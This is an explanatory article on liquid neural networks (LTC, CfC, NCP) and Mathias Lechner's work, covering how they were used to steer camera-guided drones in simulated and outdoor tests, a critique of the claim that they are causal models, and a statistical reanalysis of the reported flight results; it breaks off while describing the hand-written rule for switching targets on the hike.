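# Mathias Lechner and liquid neural networks for drone navigation in unfamiliar environments

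## The flying task and the networks

A liquid neural network is a small recurrent neural network (one that carries a memory from each moment to the next) whose neurons respond faster or slower depending on their input. The computer scientist Mathias Lechner helped invent these networks with Ramin Hasani, Daniela Rus and other researchers in Austria and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

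In two papers, the team used liquid networks to fly drones that steer by camera. Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues flew drones in a simulator (*Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, 2021). Chahine, Hasani and colleagues flew a real quadrotor outdoors (*Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, 2023). In both papers, the researchers report that liquid networks keep working in conditions where other networks fail, and they attribute this to the liquid networks learning what causes success in the task.

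In the outdoor task, the drone starts about 10 metres from an object, usually a red camping chair, and has to fly to within 2 metres of it while keeping it in the centre of the picture. The network's only input is camera images. The chair is not marked in the training images, and the network is given no description of it. A human pilot recorded the training flights in woodland in summer, autumn and winter. The researchers then tested the drone in places such as a campus lawn with buildings in view and a brick patio with other chairs. These tests are out of distribution, meaning that their conditions differ systematically from those of the training data.

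### Learning from recorded flights

Both teams used imitation learning, which trains a controller to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. As the expert flies, a computer stores each camera image with the matching action. Training then adjusts the network's weights until its output for each image is close to the expert's. In 2023 the expert was the human pilot. In 2021 it was a path-planning program that found a clear route through the simulated obstacles and followed a smooth curve along it.

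A network can do well on such recordings and still fly badly. Every recorded image comes from the expert's path, so the network's error on one image has no effect on the next. In flight, the network's commands determine the next camera image, which engineers call a closed loop. A small error to the left leaves the chair slightly too far to the right in the following image. If the expert never let the chair drift there, the training data contain no example of how to recover, and the next error is likely to be larger.

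Small risks also add up over a flight. If a network had a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake on each image, then at 20 images a second it would complete a ten-second flight only about 13% of the time.

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) found this gap in networks they trained to steer a car. The network with the best score on recorded driving, a standard recurrent network, failed to drive properly under environmental disturbances. The gap was starker for the simulated drones, where the network with the best score on recorded forest flights completed 4% of its live runs on the longest task. One established remedy, DAgger, alternates between running the trained controller and collecting more expert data. The two drone papers relied on flights recorded in advance.

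Some of the trouble is that a network can learn the wrong cue. In a 2019 paper, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on a cue that merely accompanies the expert's action. Chahine and colleagues give an example from flying. While a pilot flies forward, the camera images show forward motion, so a network could score well by commanding forward speed whenever it detects that motion. But the motion is an effect of the command, not a reason for it. In a closed loop, this rule would keep a moving drone moving but would never start a hovering one.

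Scenery can mislead a network in the same way. If the chair always stood in front of the same row of trees, a network that steered for the trees would have the same error on the original recordings as one that steered for the chair. The difference would show only after someone moved the chair.

### The liquid time-constant neuron

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020) introduced the original liquid network, the liquid time-constant network (LTC), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*.

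Let x be the neuron's state, a single number that changes over time. With no input, the state leaks away:

dx/dt = −x/τ

Here τ (tau) is the time constant. Over each period of length τ, x loses about 63% of its remaining value. Now add a synapse, the connection through which input I reaches the neuron:

S = f(x, I) (A − x)

The function f is a small neural network layer whose output measures how strongly the synapse is active. A is a fixed level, learned in training, towards which the synapse pulls the state. The pull weakens as x approaches A. Both pieces come from models of nerve cells in small animals, where a cell's voltage leaks away and each open synapse draws it towards a characteristic voltage. Adding S to the leak and collecting the terms in x gives the LTC equation:

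dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

The function f appears twice. In the last term, it helps set the level at which x settles. Inside the bracket, which is the decay rate, it sets how fast x gets there. The neuron's effective time constant is therefore 1/(1/τ + f) rather than τ. An older design, the continuous-time recurrent network, has the equation dx/dt = −x/τ + f, whose decay rate stays fixed whatever the input.

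The difference can be seen in an example where τ = 1 second, A = 1, and the input is held steady so that f is constant.

| Input | f (per second) | Effective time constant | Level at which x settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 s | 0 |
| Weak | 0.25 | 0.8 s | 0.2 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.5 s | 0.5 |
| Strong | 4 | 0.2 s | 0.8 |

If x starts at zero, then after a fifth of a second of input it reaches 0.51 under the strong input and 0.04 under the weak one. The strong input makes the neuron's final level four times as high, and the neuron approaches that level four times as fast.

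Hasani and colleagues prove that the effective time constant stays between τ/(1 + τW) and τ, where W is an upper bound that depends on the neuron's incoming connections. This proof assumes that f is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is never negative. They also prove that the state stays between the lowest and highest of zero and the values of A, however large the input grows.

That assumption matters because the same paper allows other functions, including tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With f = −0.5, the neuron in the table would slow to a time constant of 2 seconds. If f fell below −1/τ, the leak would turn into growth for as long as f stayed there. So a stronger input makes the neuron faster in the sigmoid version, but not in every network that fits the equation.

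In general the LTC equation has no exact solution on paper, and a computer has to advance it in small steps. The team wrote a solver for the purpose, with the update

x(t + Δt) = [x(t) + Δt f A] / [1 + Δt (1/τ + f)]

For the strong input above, one step of 0.1 seconds gives x = 0.27, two steps of half that length give 0.29, and the exact value is 0.31. Greater accuracy requires more steps, and the network has to repeat them for every image.

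### The closed-form version

The closed-form continuous-time network, or CfC, does not need the solver. In *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022) began with the simplest LTC, a single neuron with one input and no connection to itself, and derived an approximate formula for its state at any time t. The influence of the initial state decays exponentially in this formula.

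They then changed the formula so that it would train well. The exponential fades so fast that the training signal fades with it, so they put a sigmoid, σ, in its place. They also replaced the fixed constants with learned networks, g and h, which share their first layers with f. The result is

x(t) = σ(−f(x, I) t) g(x, I) + [1 − σ(−f(x, I) t)] h(x, I)

The state is a blend of two candidate values, g and h, and f controls how quickly the blend shifts from g to h. At t = 0 the two have equal weight. At t = 1, g still has 38% of the weight in a neuron with f = 0.5, but only 2% in one with f = 4. The input still controls the speed of response through f, and one evaluation of the formula replaces the series of solver steps. The 2022 paper reports that CfCs are between one and five orders of magnitude faster than networks that need a solver. The CfC is based on the LTC but is not mathematically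 equivalent to it, because the sigmoid and the learned g and h do not follow from the LTC equation.

*Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) uses CfCs in discrete steps and leaves t out of the formula. It treats f as an adaptive gate, since f no longer acts as a time constant in that setting. When images arrive at a fixed interval, t is constant, and a CfC looks much like older recurrent networks, which also use learned gates to mix old and new information.

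### Wiring and pipeline

A neural circuit policy, or NCP, connects LTC neurons in four layers modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Sensory neurons take in the features of the image, interneurons and then command neurons process them, and motor neurons produce the output. Most possible connections are missing. The car controller that Lechner and colleagues built in 2020 had 32 input features, 19 control neurons and 253 synapses, compared with the 969 synapses needed to connect every feature and every neuron to every neuron.

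The labels "NCP" and "CfC" in the drone papers can be misleading. In the 2023 tests, both refer to sparse four-layer networks, but their neurons use different equations. Of the two, the 2021 tests included only the NCP.

In the 2023 system, each colour image, 144 by 256 pixels, first passes through convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across it to pick out visual patterns and reduce it to 128 numbers. The recurrent network combines these numbers with its memory and outputs velocity commands, which the drone's built-in flight controller turns into rotor speeds. Chahine and colleagues avoided very large models because all of this runs on a small computer aboard the drone.

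The simulated drones of 2021 used a similar chain, with images of 256 by 256 pixels, four convolutional layers and 32 recurrent neurons, but they were trained to predict the direction of the drone's next movement without its speed. In both studies, every recurrent network had convolutional layers of the same design. Each set of layers was trained together with its own recurrent network, so two drones could learn to respond to different things in the same image.

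The teams compared liquid networks with six other designs:

| Rival network | How it handles time | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (long short-term memory) | Updates a memory cell at each step, with learned gates that store, clear and retrieve its contents | 2021, 2023 |
| ODE-RNN | Adds a learned differential equation to an ordinary recurrent network, so that its state evolves continuously | 2021, 2023 |
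| CT-GRU | Continuous-time counterpart of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), another network with learned gates | 2021 |
| GRU-ODE | Pairs a GRU with a learned differential equation | 2023 |
| Temporal convolution | Slides learned filters along a stretch of past inputs, whose length the designer has to fix | 2023 |
| Single-frame CNN | Uses convolutional layers on the current image alone and has no memory | 2021 |

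Three of the six (ODE-RNN, CT-GRU and GRU-ODE) also work in continuous time. Vorbach and colleagues chose to include such networks because they argue that the LTC equation, not continuous time alone, makes a network a causal model.

### Lechner's part

The work belongs to a team, and Lechner's share varies from paper to paper. He was first author of a forerunner, *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), in which he and two co-authors proposed controlling robots with a circuit taken from the worm. He and Hasani contributed equally to the LTC paper and the 2022 CfC paper. Lechner was lead author of the 2020 NCP paper, which also draws on Hasani's doctoral dissertation.

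Lechner is further down the author lists of the drone papers, fourth of five in 2021 and sixth of eight in 2023. The 2023 paper's contribution statement credits Hasani, Rus and three others with conceiving the work, and lists Lechner among those who contributed to research design, data curation, implementation and analysis.

Lechner studied at the Vienna University of Technology and earned his doctorate under Thomas Henzinger at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria in 2022. He is now chief technology officer of Liquid AI, which he founded with Hasani, Rus and Alexander Amini, another co-author of both drone papers. The company's models are far larger than the networks flown on the drones. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes its LFM2 models as "liquid-inspired" and gives their size as 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters.

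## The argument that liquid networks are causal models

Vorbach and colleagues give a mathematical reason why liquid networks might ignore the scenery. They argue in Proposition 1 that an LTC is a dynamic causal model (DCM), a kind of equation that neuroscientists use to study how brain regions influence one another. Their proof shows that the LTC equation has terms through which an input can act on the network, but not that a trained LTC has learned what causes success in a flying task. An older kind of continuous-time network also meets the proof's condition.

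### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which sets the variable's value from its direct causes:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ (short for "parents") are the direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ stands for random outside influences, and fᵢ is the rule that combines them. The symbol := gives the equation a direction, so changing a parent can change Xᵢ, but forcing Xᵢ to a new value does not change its parents.

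An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what it affects. In the model, it replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. In the earlier example, a chair always stands in front of the same trees. Let P be the chair's position in the picture, T the trees' position and Y the pilot's turning command. The pilot steers by the chair, so the true equation is Y := k(P), although Y := k(T) fits the recordings equally well. Moving the chair is an intervention that changes P but not T, so the two equations then give different values of Y.

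Vorbach and colleagues include identifying the functions fᵢ in causal learning. By that definition, a network that has learned what causes the pilot's commands must compute k(P) rather than k(T).

The same ideas apply to differential equations. In *Beyond Predictions in Neural ODEs*, Aliee, Theis and Kilbertus (2021) count one variable as a cause of another if the second variable's rate of change depends on the first. An intervention can hold a variable at a fixed value or replace the equation that governs it. A physicist's equations for a pendulum predict what happens if someone holds the pendulum still, while a purely statistical model predicts reliably only under the conditions in which its data were collected. Vorbach and colleagues hoped to make neural networks more like the physicist's equations.

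### Dynamic causal models

Friston, Harrison and Penny (2003), in *Dynamic causal modelling*, developed DCMs to analyse brain scans taken during experiments. The basic equation is

dx/dt = (A₀ + I·B) x + C·I

where x is the activity of the brain regions and I is an input that the experimenter controls, such as a picture on a screen. Vorbach and colleagues write the first matrix as A. The subscript here distinguishes it from the level A in the LTC equation.

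- A₀ is the coupling between regions when there is no input.
- B is the change that the input makes to this coupling.
- C is the direct effect of the input on each region.

For example, a moving pattern might drive a visual region directly, through C, while an instruction to pay attention might strengthen that region's connection to another, through B. Vorbach and colleagues call influences through C external interventions and those through B internal interventions.

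The DCM equation approximates some more complicated function, dx/dt = F(x, I), and its coefficients are derivatives of F. C is ∂F/∂I at x = 0, which is how much a small rise in the input changes dx/dt. B is ∂²F/∂x∂I, which is how much the input changes the effect of x on dx/dt.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

According to the proposition, if f is Lipschitz-continuous, an LTC can account for internal and external interventions through its weights and therefore forms a DCM. Lipschitz continuity means that the output of f never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The proof has two parts.

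The first part of the argument is that the LTC equation has only one solution from any starting state. Some equations have several solutions. For example, if dx/dt = √x and x starts at zero, x can stay at zero forever or grow as t²/4. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem guarantees a single solution when the right-hand side is Lipschitz-continuous, and Hasani and colleagues had already used it to prove uniqueness for LTCs.

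The second part is that the coefficients B and C exist. For one neuron, the LTC equation can be rearranged as

F = −x/τ + f·(A − x), with f = tanh(Wr x + W I + b)

where W is the weight on the input, Wr is the weight on the neuron's own state and b is a constant. The slope of tanh is 1 − f², so differentiating with respect to the input gives

∂F/∂I = W(1 − f²)(A − x)

Setting x to zero gives the external coefficient:

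C = W(1 − f²)A

Differentiating ∂F/∂I again, this time with respect to x, gives the internal coefficient:

B = W(f² − 1)[2Wr f(A − x) + 1]

Vorbach and colleagues conclude that changing the weights W, Wr and A controls both the internal and external interventions, and that the LTC is therefore a DCM.

### The same test on an ordinary neuron

Published criticism of Proposition 1 is hard to find. The objections below come from analyzing the paper's equations, except where another source is cited.

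Vorbach and colleagues accept that a neural ODE, a network whose state follows a learned differential equation, also has a unique solution when f is Lipschitz-continuous. Uniqueness therefore does not distinguish LTCs from neural ODEs, so the argument depends on B and C.

The neural ODE that they reject is dx/dt = f(x, t, θ), where θ stands for the weights. It has no input, so B and C are both zero. The LTC in the proof does have an input. A fairer comparison would give the same input to the older continuous-time recurrent neuron:

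dx/dt = −x/τ + tanh(Wr x + W I + b)

When W = 0.5, Wr = 1, A = 1 and x = I = 0, f is 0.46 if b = 0.5 and zero if b = 0.

| Neuron | C (b = 0.5) | B (b = 0.5) | B (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTC with input | 0.39 | −0.76 | −0.50 |
| Ordinary neuron with input | 0.39 | −0.36 | 0 |
| LTC without input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary neuron without input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At b = 0.5, the two neurons with an input have both coefficients and the two without one have neither, so the input makes the difference. B and C exist for any smooth function of a state and an input, and they are nonzero for most weights.

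The complaint about neural ODEs without inputs has independent support. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Intervention Modeling*, Gwak, Sim and colleagues (2020) argue that such networks handle outside events badly, such as a patient receiving a drug. They added a second learned function for the interventions, which improved predictions on simulated and real data. But every rival network in the drone tests already receives camera images as input. In the ODE-RNN, the images enter through the recurrent part of the network rather than the differential equation.

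The last column of the table shows a difference in the LTC's favour. An ordinary neuron has a non-zero B only because tanh is curved, and that curvature is zero at b = 0. The LTC equation multiplies f by x, so the input would change the neuron's decay rate even if f were a straight line. In this respect the LTC is closer to the DCM equation. But the advantage does not hold at every setting. With b = 0.5 and Wr = −1.08, the LTC's B is zero and the ordinary neuron's is 0.39.

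Vorbach and colleagues list LSTMs among the models that are not causal, but they concede that an LSTM's gates could count as an implicit intervention on its state. They see no direct way to settle the question, because an LSTM has no direct relation to a DCM. But the lack of a proof is not evidence that LSTMs fail the test. At each step, an LSTM's forget gate multiplies the old memory by a number that depends on the new input. If the network's previous output is held fixed, the discrete-time counterpart of B is the slope of this gate with respect to the input, which is non-zero whenever the input's weight is non-zero.

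### Training by gradient descent

Vorbach and colleagues go on to argue that training an LTC by gradient descent yields a causal model. Training needs to know how a small change in the network's state at time t would affect the final loss L, the mismatch with the expert's actions. This quantity is a(t) = ∂L/∂x(t). For one neuron, it follows the equation

da/dt = −a · ∂F/∂x

A computer solves this equation backwards from the end of the recording, and a further integral gives the adjustment for each weight. The solver can retrace the network's states because the LTC's solution is unique. The paper concludes from this and Proposition 1 that interventions during training help the network learn the causal mapping.

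The authors offer no separate proof of that conclusion. The backward calculation shows how to train an LTC, but it comes from work on neural ODEs, which they do not accept as causal in their general form. The loss does not favour true causes either, because k(T) fits the recordings as well as k(P) does.

The LTC equation might still make training more likely to find one solution than the other. Vorbach and colleagues suggest that LTCs have such a tendency, called an inductive bias, but the proof doesn't show that it favours chairs over trees.

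### Three meanings of "causal"

The drone papers use "causal" for three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does Proposition 1 establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The equation has terms for inputs | Calculus | Yes, but the same holds for ordinary networks with inputs |
| The trained weights encode the task's real causes | Tests that change the target and the scenery separately | No |
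| The controller works in new places | Flights in new places | No |

The largest step in the argument is from the equation to the trained weights. Aliee and colleagues prove that even a perfect recording of a system can fit several different equations. For example, suppose two variables both start at 1 and decay as e^(−t). The first variable's equation could be dx₁/dt = −x₁ or dx₁/dt = −x₂, and the recording fits both. If someone holds x₂ at 1, x₁ still decays towards zero under the first equation but falls without limit under the second.

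In practice the problem is sometimes milder. Aliee and colleagues trained neural ODEs without inputs on recordings alone, with a penalty that favoured fewer connections. In a simulated predator–prey system, the network correctly predicted that clamping one population would make the other grow or shrink exponentially, although the exact numbers drifted. This result also counts against the idea that a network needs an input term to predict interventions. Such a term matters for influences from outside the system, but not for clamping a variable the network already represents.

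More recently, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, studied models that infer a system's hidden variables from measurements. They proved that suitable interventions can identify the hidden variables and their dynamics, apart from the variables' order, scale and zero point. The proof requires, among other conditions, that for every pair of hidden variables, some experiment intervenes on exactly one of them.

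Tolle and colleagues also simulated a system with two stable states. A flexible nonlinear model recovered how the system moves between them, but only with interventions. A linear model failed even with interventions because it was too simple. In this example, both a suitable equation and interventions were necessary.

For the drones, this suggests looking at the training data as well as the network. In the 2021 simulations, a program placed the static target, a red cube, at random in the unoccupied space. Random placement helps separate the target from any particular piece of scenery, much as moving the chair would. But every network trained on data of this kind, so it doesn't support the LTC equation in particular.

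A network that had learned the right cause, and so steered by the chair, could still fail where glare hides the chair from its convolutional layers. Success in a new place also doesn't prove that the network learned the right cause, because a network that steers toward any large red object would reach a red chair on an empty lawn.

### How DCM studies support causal conclusions

In neuroscience, a DCM is both an equation and part of a method. *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling* (Stephan, Penny and colleagues, 2010) describes the method as a framework for inferring hidden neuronal states from measurements of brain activity. The method's causal conclusions depend on two features that Proposition 1 does not provide.

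Friston and colleagues assume that the inputs are known and that the experimenter designed them. If the experimenter decides in advance when a picture appears, the brain's activity cannot have caused it to appear. In a flight recording, however, each camera image depends on how the expert has just flown.

The other feature is model comparison, in which researchers fit several possible wirings to the same data and calculate how well the data support each one, with a penalty for complexity. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI*, a study of Parkinson's disease, compared 48 models. The same model was most likely on two separate days, and a different one was most likely for patients who had stopped their medication. The choice of model was more reliable than the estimated strengths of the connections within it.

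Vorbach and colleagues compared the success rates of different network designs, which can show which design flies best. They did not compare rival explanations of what a given network has learned to steer by, and the success rates do not test those explanations.

Even with these safeguards, DCM is disputed. Gabriele Lohmann and colleagues criticised the number of possible models, the procedure for choosing among them and the difficulty of validating the winner. Just five brain regions have 20 possible one-way connections, which allow more than a million wirings. Other researchers replied, and Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues answered them in *Response to commentaries on our paper* (2013). *Second waves, social distancing, and the spread of COVID-19 across the USA*, which applies DCM to an epidemic, acknowledges a related limit in that its results depend entirely on the models the researchers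 chose to evaluate. Calling a network a DCM therefore does not guarantee that it represents true causes.

### Changes in the wording

The claims changed between the three published accounts. Vorbach and colleagues posted the preprint in June 2021 and revised it that August. It includes the heading "Neural ODEs are not causal models", and its LTC equation omits the input that the proof uses. They also call the claim about gradient training a "core finding".

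Vorbach and colleagues are more careful in the conference version. Its heading is "Neural ODEs cannot account for external interventions", and they now accept that a neural ODE has "temporal causation", in which past states determine future ones. They add the input to the LTC equation, explain that neural ODEs fail because they lack "input-dependent terms", and drop the phrase "core finding". But they still write that NCPs can learn "the true causation of a given task", which is a much stronger claim than that NCPs have input-dependent terms.

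In 2023, Chahine and colleagues made the broader claim central to their paper. They say liquid networks are robust because they can capture a task's true cause and effect, and write that this "can be shown analytically" because LTCs are DCMs. They cite the 2021 proof and add that f must be bounded and always increasing. The tanh function meets both conditions, whether it is used in an ordinary neuron or an LTC.

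The 2023 paper also describes the flying task with a causal diagram, T → C → V. The task (T) determines the positions of the drone and the objects around it (C), and these determine the images (V). Chahine and colleagues conclude from this that a network should avoid the forward-motion error of causal confusion, and that it should respond to the task rather than to other patterns in the scenery. They report that almost all the networks met the first requirement after they added altered and synthetic images to the training data, so meeting it did not depend on the liquid equation. The problem of the chair and the trees concerns the second requirement. The researchers drew the diagram themselves to describe what a good network should learn, and did not recover it from a trained network.

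The 2023 paper also extends the causal claim to CfCs, but Proposition 1 covers only the LTC's differential equation, not the CfC formula. A similar calculation would give input coefficients for a CfC, but also for other smooth networks with gates.

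## The flight tests in simulation and outdoors

Both teams compared the networks by having each one steer a drone and counting how often it reached the target. The liquid networks had the highest success rates in most tests, sometimes by a wide margin, but an older kind of network did as well or better in several conditions.

### The simulated tasks

Vorbach and colleagues ran their tests in AirSim, Microsoft's drone simulator, with recordings from a redwood forest and a residential neighbourhood. The target was a red cube, and there were three tasks:

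- **Static target.** The cube stays in one place less than 25 metres away, usually in view from the start.
- **Chase.** The cube moves along a smooth random path 20 to 30 metres long, and the drone has to follow it.
- **Hike.** Several cubes, at least 10 metres apart, mark a route across the surfaces of obstacles. The drone has to reach them in turn.

The path-planning program that served as the expert kept the camera pointed at the target throughout. Each recurrent network trained on sequences of 64 consecutive images, about three seconds of flight.

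All the training flights took place in clear weather. The researchers then flew each network 50 times in each condition, some of which included simulated fog or rain. These tests therefore measure how well a network performs in unfamiliar weather rather than in new scenery. The table gives the percentage of flights that succeeded.

| Task and condition | NCP | LSTM | ODE-RNN | CT-GRU | Single-frame CNN |
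|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static target, clear | 48 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| Static target, fog | 40 | 22 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Static target, light rain | 52 | 22 | 18 | 60 | 32 |
| Static target, heavy rain | 60 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 2 |
| Static target, view blocked at times | 32 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 4 |
| Chase, clear | 78 | 66 | 52 | 38 | 50 |
| Chase, fog | 52 | 62 | 42 | 36 | 42 |
| Chase, light rain | 84 | 56 | 62 | 48 | 54 |
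| Chase, heavy rain | 54 | 44 | 44 | 42 | 28 |
| Hike, clear | 30 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The NCP, the only liquid network in this study, came first in eight of the ten conditions. Its clearest leads were on the hike, which it completed 15 times compared with 2 for the next best network, and on the static target in heavy rain, where it succeeded 30 times compared with 16.

Many of the other gaps are small enough to be chance. With 50 flights, a success rate near 50% has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 7 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10 points, so a gap has to reach roughly 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Besides the two leads above, only the NCP's lead in the light-rain chase is that large. On the static target in clear weather, the NCP beat the CT-GRU by 48% to 40%, a difference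 of four flights. The NCP lost two conditions by similarly small margins, trailing the CT-GRU by 8 points on the static target in light rain and the LSTM by 10 in the foggy chase.

The effect of the weather was also uneven. The NCP's success rate in reaching the static target was 12 percentage points higher in heavy rain than in clear weather, and the CT-GRU's rose from 40% in clear weather to 60% in light rain. Sampling error could account for the NCP's rise, while the CT-GRU's is at the edge of what chance would produce. Every network, however, did worse in fog on both tasks. In the chase, fog reduced the NCP's success rate the most, from 78% to 52%, while the LSTM's fell only from 66% to 62%.

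The text of the 2021 paper doesn't match its table in three places. Vorbach and colleagues write that all the models did worse in heavy rain, but in the table the NCP did better on the static target and the CT-GRU did slightly better in the chase. They also write that only the NCP could complete the hike, but in the table the LSTM completed it once and the ODE-RNN twice. They give the single-frame CNN's success rate with a blocked view as 14% in the text and 4% in the table. The 4% is probably right, because they describe this rate as at least 50% lower than those of the recurrent networks, the lowest of which was 20%.

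### Scores on recorded flights

Vorbach and colleagues also scored the recurrent networks on recorded flights kept out of training. The score compares the direction a network predicts with the direction the expert took. It is −1 if the two always match and 0 if they are at right angles, so lower is better. The table lists the scores on forest recordings beside the success rates in live flight, which the paper does not break down by environment.

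| Network | Chase, recorded | Chase, live | Hike, recorded | Hike, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODE-RNN | −0.967 | 52% | −0.896 | 4% |
| CT-GRU | −0.958 | 38% | −0.359 | 0% |
| LSTM | −0.943 | 66% | −0.273 | 2% |
| NCP | −0.936 | 78% | −0.676 | 30% |

Scores on recorded chases were a poor guide to success in live ones. The NCP had the worst score on the recorded chases but the best success rate in live chases. On the neighbourhood recordings, the CT-GRU had the best chase score, −0.979, but it was the least successful network in live chases.

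A score of −0.967 corresponds to a constant error of about 15 degrees, and −0.936 to one of about 21 degrees. In live flight, this difference can matter less than whether the network corrects its errors.

### The outdoor flights

Chahine and colleagues moved the test to real scenery. They used a DJI M300, a commercial quadrotor, with a stabilised camera that stayed level as the drone tilted. In the woods, the pilot flew to five targets, including a storage box, a radio-controlled car and the camping chair. The researchers trained each network on all five, then further on the chair alone. They tested with the chair because it is large enough to fill much of the picture from a safe distance.

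Each network made 40 flights in each of four places:

- **Training Woods**, with the chair in roughly the same positions as in the training flights.
- **Alternative Woods**, a nearby spot with a different background.
- **Urban Lawn**, the lawn on the MIT campus, with large reflective metal structures in view.
- **Urban Patio**, the brick patio, where some of the other chairs were also red.

The chair was in view at the start of every flight, on the left, in the centre or on the right. A flight succeeded if the drone settled within 2 metres of the chair and kept it in the centre of the picture for 10 seconds. It failed if the chair left the picture and the drone could not bring it back, or if the drone had not reached the chair within 30 seconds. Because of the time limit, a drone that hovered with the chair in view but never approached it also failed.

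| Network | Training Woods | Alternative Woods | Urban Lawn | Urban Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Temporal convolution | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Alternative Woods test resembles the earlier example of moving the chair away from its row of trees. A network that had learned to steer by the original background should have failed there. The LSTM reached the chair on 37 of 40 flights and each liquid network on 38, so this test is not evidence that the LSTM had learned the wrong cue.

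The patio separated them. The CfC and the LSTM had been almost level in the Training Woods, at 85% and 82.5%. On the patio the CfC fell to 67.5% and the LSTM to 27.5%, which is 27 successes against 11. To see whether chance could explain this gap, suppose that the two networks were equally good. The best estimate of their shared success rate is then

p = (27 + 11) / 80 = 0.475

and the standard error of the difference between them is

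√[0.475 × 0.525 × (1/40 + 1/40)] = 0.112

The observed difference is 0.675 − 0.275 = 0.40, about 3.6 standard errors. Two equally good networks would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand such comparisons.

The calculation treats the flights as independent, but flights made in the same hour shared the same light and wind, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The calculation also applies only to the two trained networks, one of each design, that the researchers selected to fly. Another LSTM trained from a different random start might have done better or worse.

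The patio had both new scenery and other chairs, so a drone could fail there because the bricks and walls confused the network or because it flew to the wrong chair. The Urban Lawn better isolates the effect of scenery, and its results do not separate the liquid networks from the rest. The CfC reached the chair on 36 flights, the LSTM on 25 and the NCP on 23. The two-flight difference between the LSTM and the NCP is not statistically significant, but the 13-flight difference between the two liquid networks, the CfC and the NCP, is as hard to attribute to chance as most of the differences in the study.

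This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, where Chahine and colleagues write that experiments showed this level of robustness to be "exclusive to liquid networks", in both their differential-equation and closed-form versions. The differential-equation version, the NCP, did no better than an LSTM on the lawn. The claim fits the patio results, where both liquid networks did best, although the NCP's lead over the LSTM was smaller, at 21 flights to 11. Kao (2022), one of the paper's co-authors, used slightly stronger wording a year earlier in a master's thesis, *Robust Flight Navigation with Liquid Neural Networks*, writing "we confirm" where the article has "experiments showed".

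The GRU-ODE scored 32.5% on the Urban Lawn, well below its 50% in the Training Woods, though Chahine and colleagues also call the lawn an exception to the model's decline outside the woods. Hasani was more restrained about the study as a whole, describing the test scenarios to MIT News as "controlled and straightforward".

### Greater distances

In the range test, the drone started farther from the chair than in training. The test was in the Training Woods, with the chair in shade, and each network flew the drone ten times from each distance.

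| Network | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| NCP | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| LSTM | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ODE-RNN | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| GRU-ODE | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Temporal convolution | 5% | 0% | 0% |

At 20 metres the chair looks half as wide as at 10 and covers a quarter as much of the picture. The LSTM succeeded ten times at 10 metres but never at 20, where the CfC still succeeded nine times. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, even with so few flights, and is among the best results for liquid networks in either paper. The 30-metre results are much weaker evidence. The CfC succeeded twice and the LSTM never, but if two equally good networks had two successes between them, one of them would have both 47% of the time.

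The 5% success rate given for the temporal convolution must be an error, since one success in ten flights is 10%. Chahine and colleagues also state in their discussion that every non-liquid network failed at 20 metres, but the ODE-RNN succeeded once at that distance.

### Turning and covering the chair

On the Urban Lawn, the researchers also turned the chair by 90 and 180 degrees, and in a separate test hung a black curtain down the middle of it. The CfC handled the turned chair best, with success rates above 80%, compared with 90% when the chair was upright and facing forward. The LSTM's success rate halved at both angles. The NCP lost about 40% of its successes at 90 degrees but almost none at 180, and the GRU-ODE reached the turned chair only once at either angle.

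The curtain changed the networks' ranking. The CfC's success rate dropped to 60% and the NCP did slightly better than its usual 57.5%, so the two liquid networks were about level. The LSTM lost about 60% of its successes, which would leave its rate near 25%. The ODE-RNN stayed at its usual 17.5%.

### The hike and its hand-written rule

On the outdoor hike, the drone had to visit three chairs in turn. The researchers scattered other objects around them, including a blue bin, a yellow chair and two red chairs of different makes. The CfC completed 14 of 20 runs, and the LSTM, the best of the non-liquid networks, completed six of 20. If the two networks were equally good, the chance of a gap at least this large would be about 1 in 40 by Fisher's exact test.

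The networks did not decide when to move on to the next chair. Chahine and colleagues wrote a rule for that, which used the network's saliency map, an image that marks which pixels its visual layers respond to most. The rule worked in four steps:

1. Discard all pixels in the map below a fixed brightness.
2. Find the largest connected bright patch that remains.
3. If the patch is larger than a fixed area, chosen to match a chair 2 metres away, count the chair as reached.
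4. Override the network and fly straight up by 1.6 metres, so that the chair drops out of view, then hand control back.

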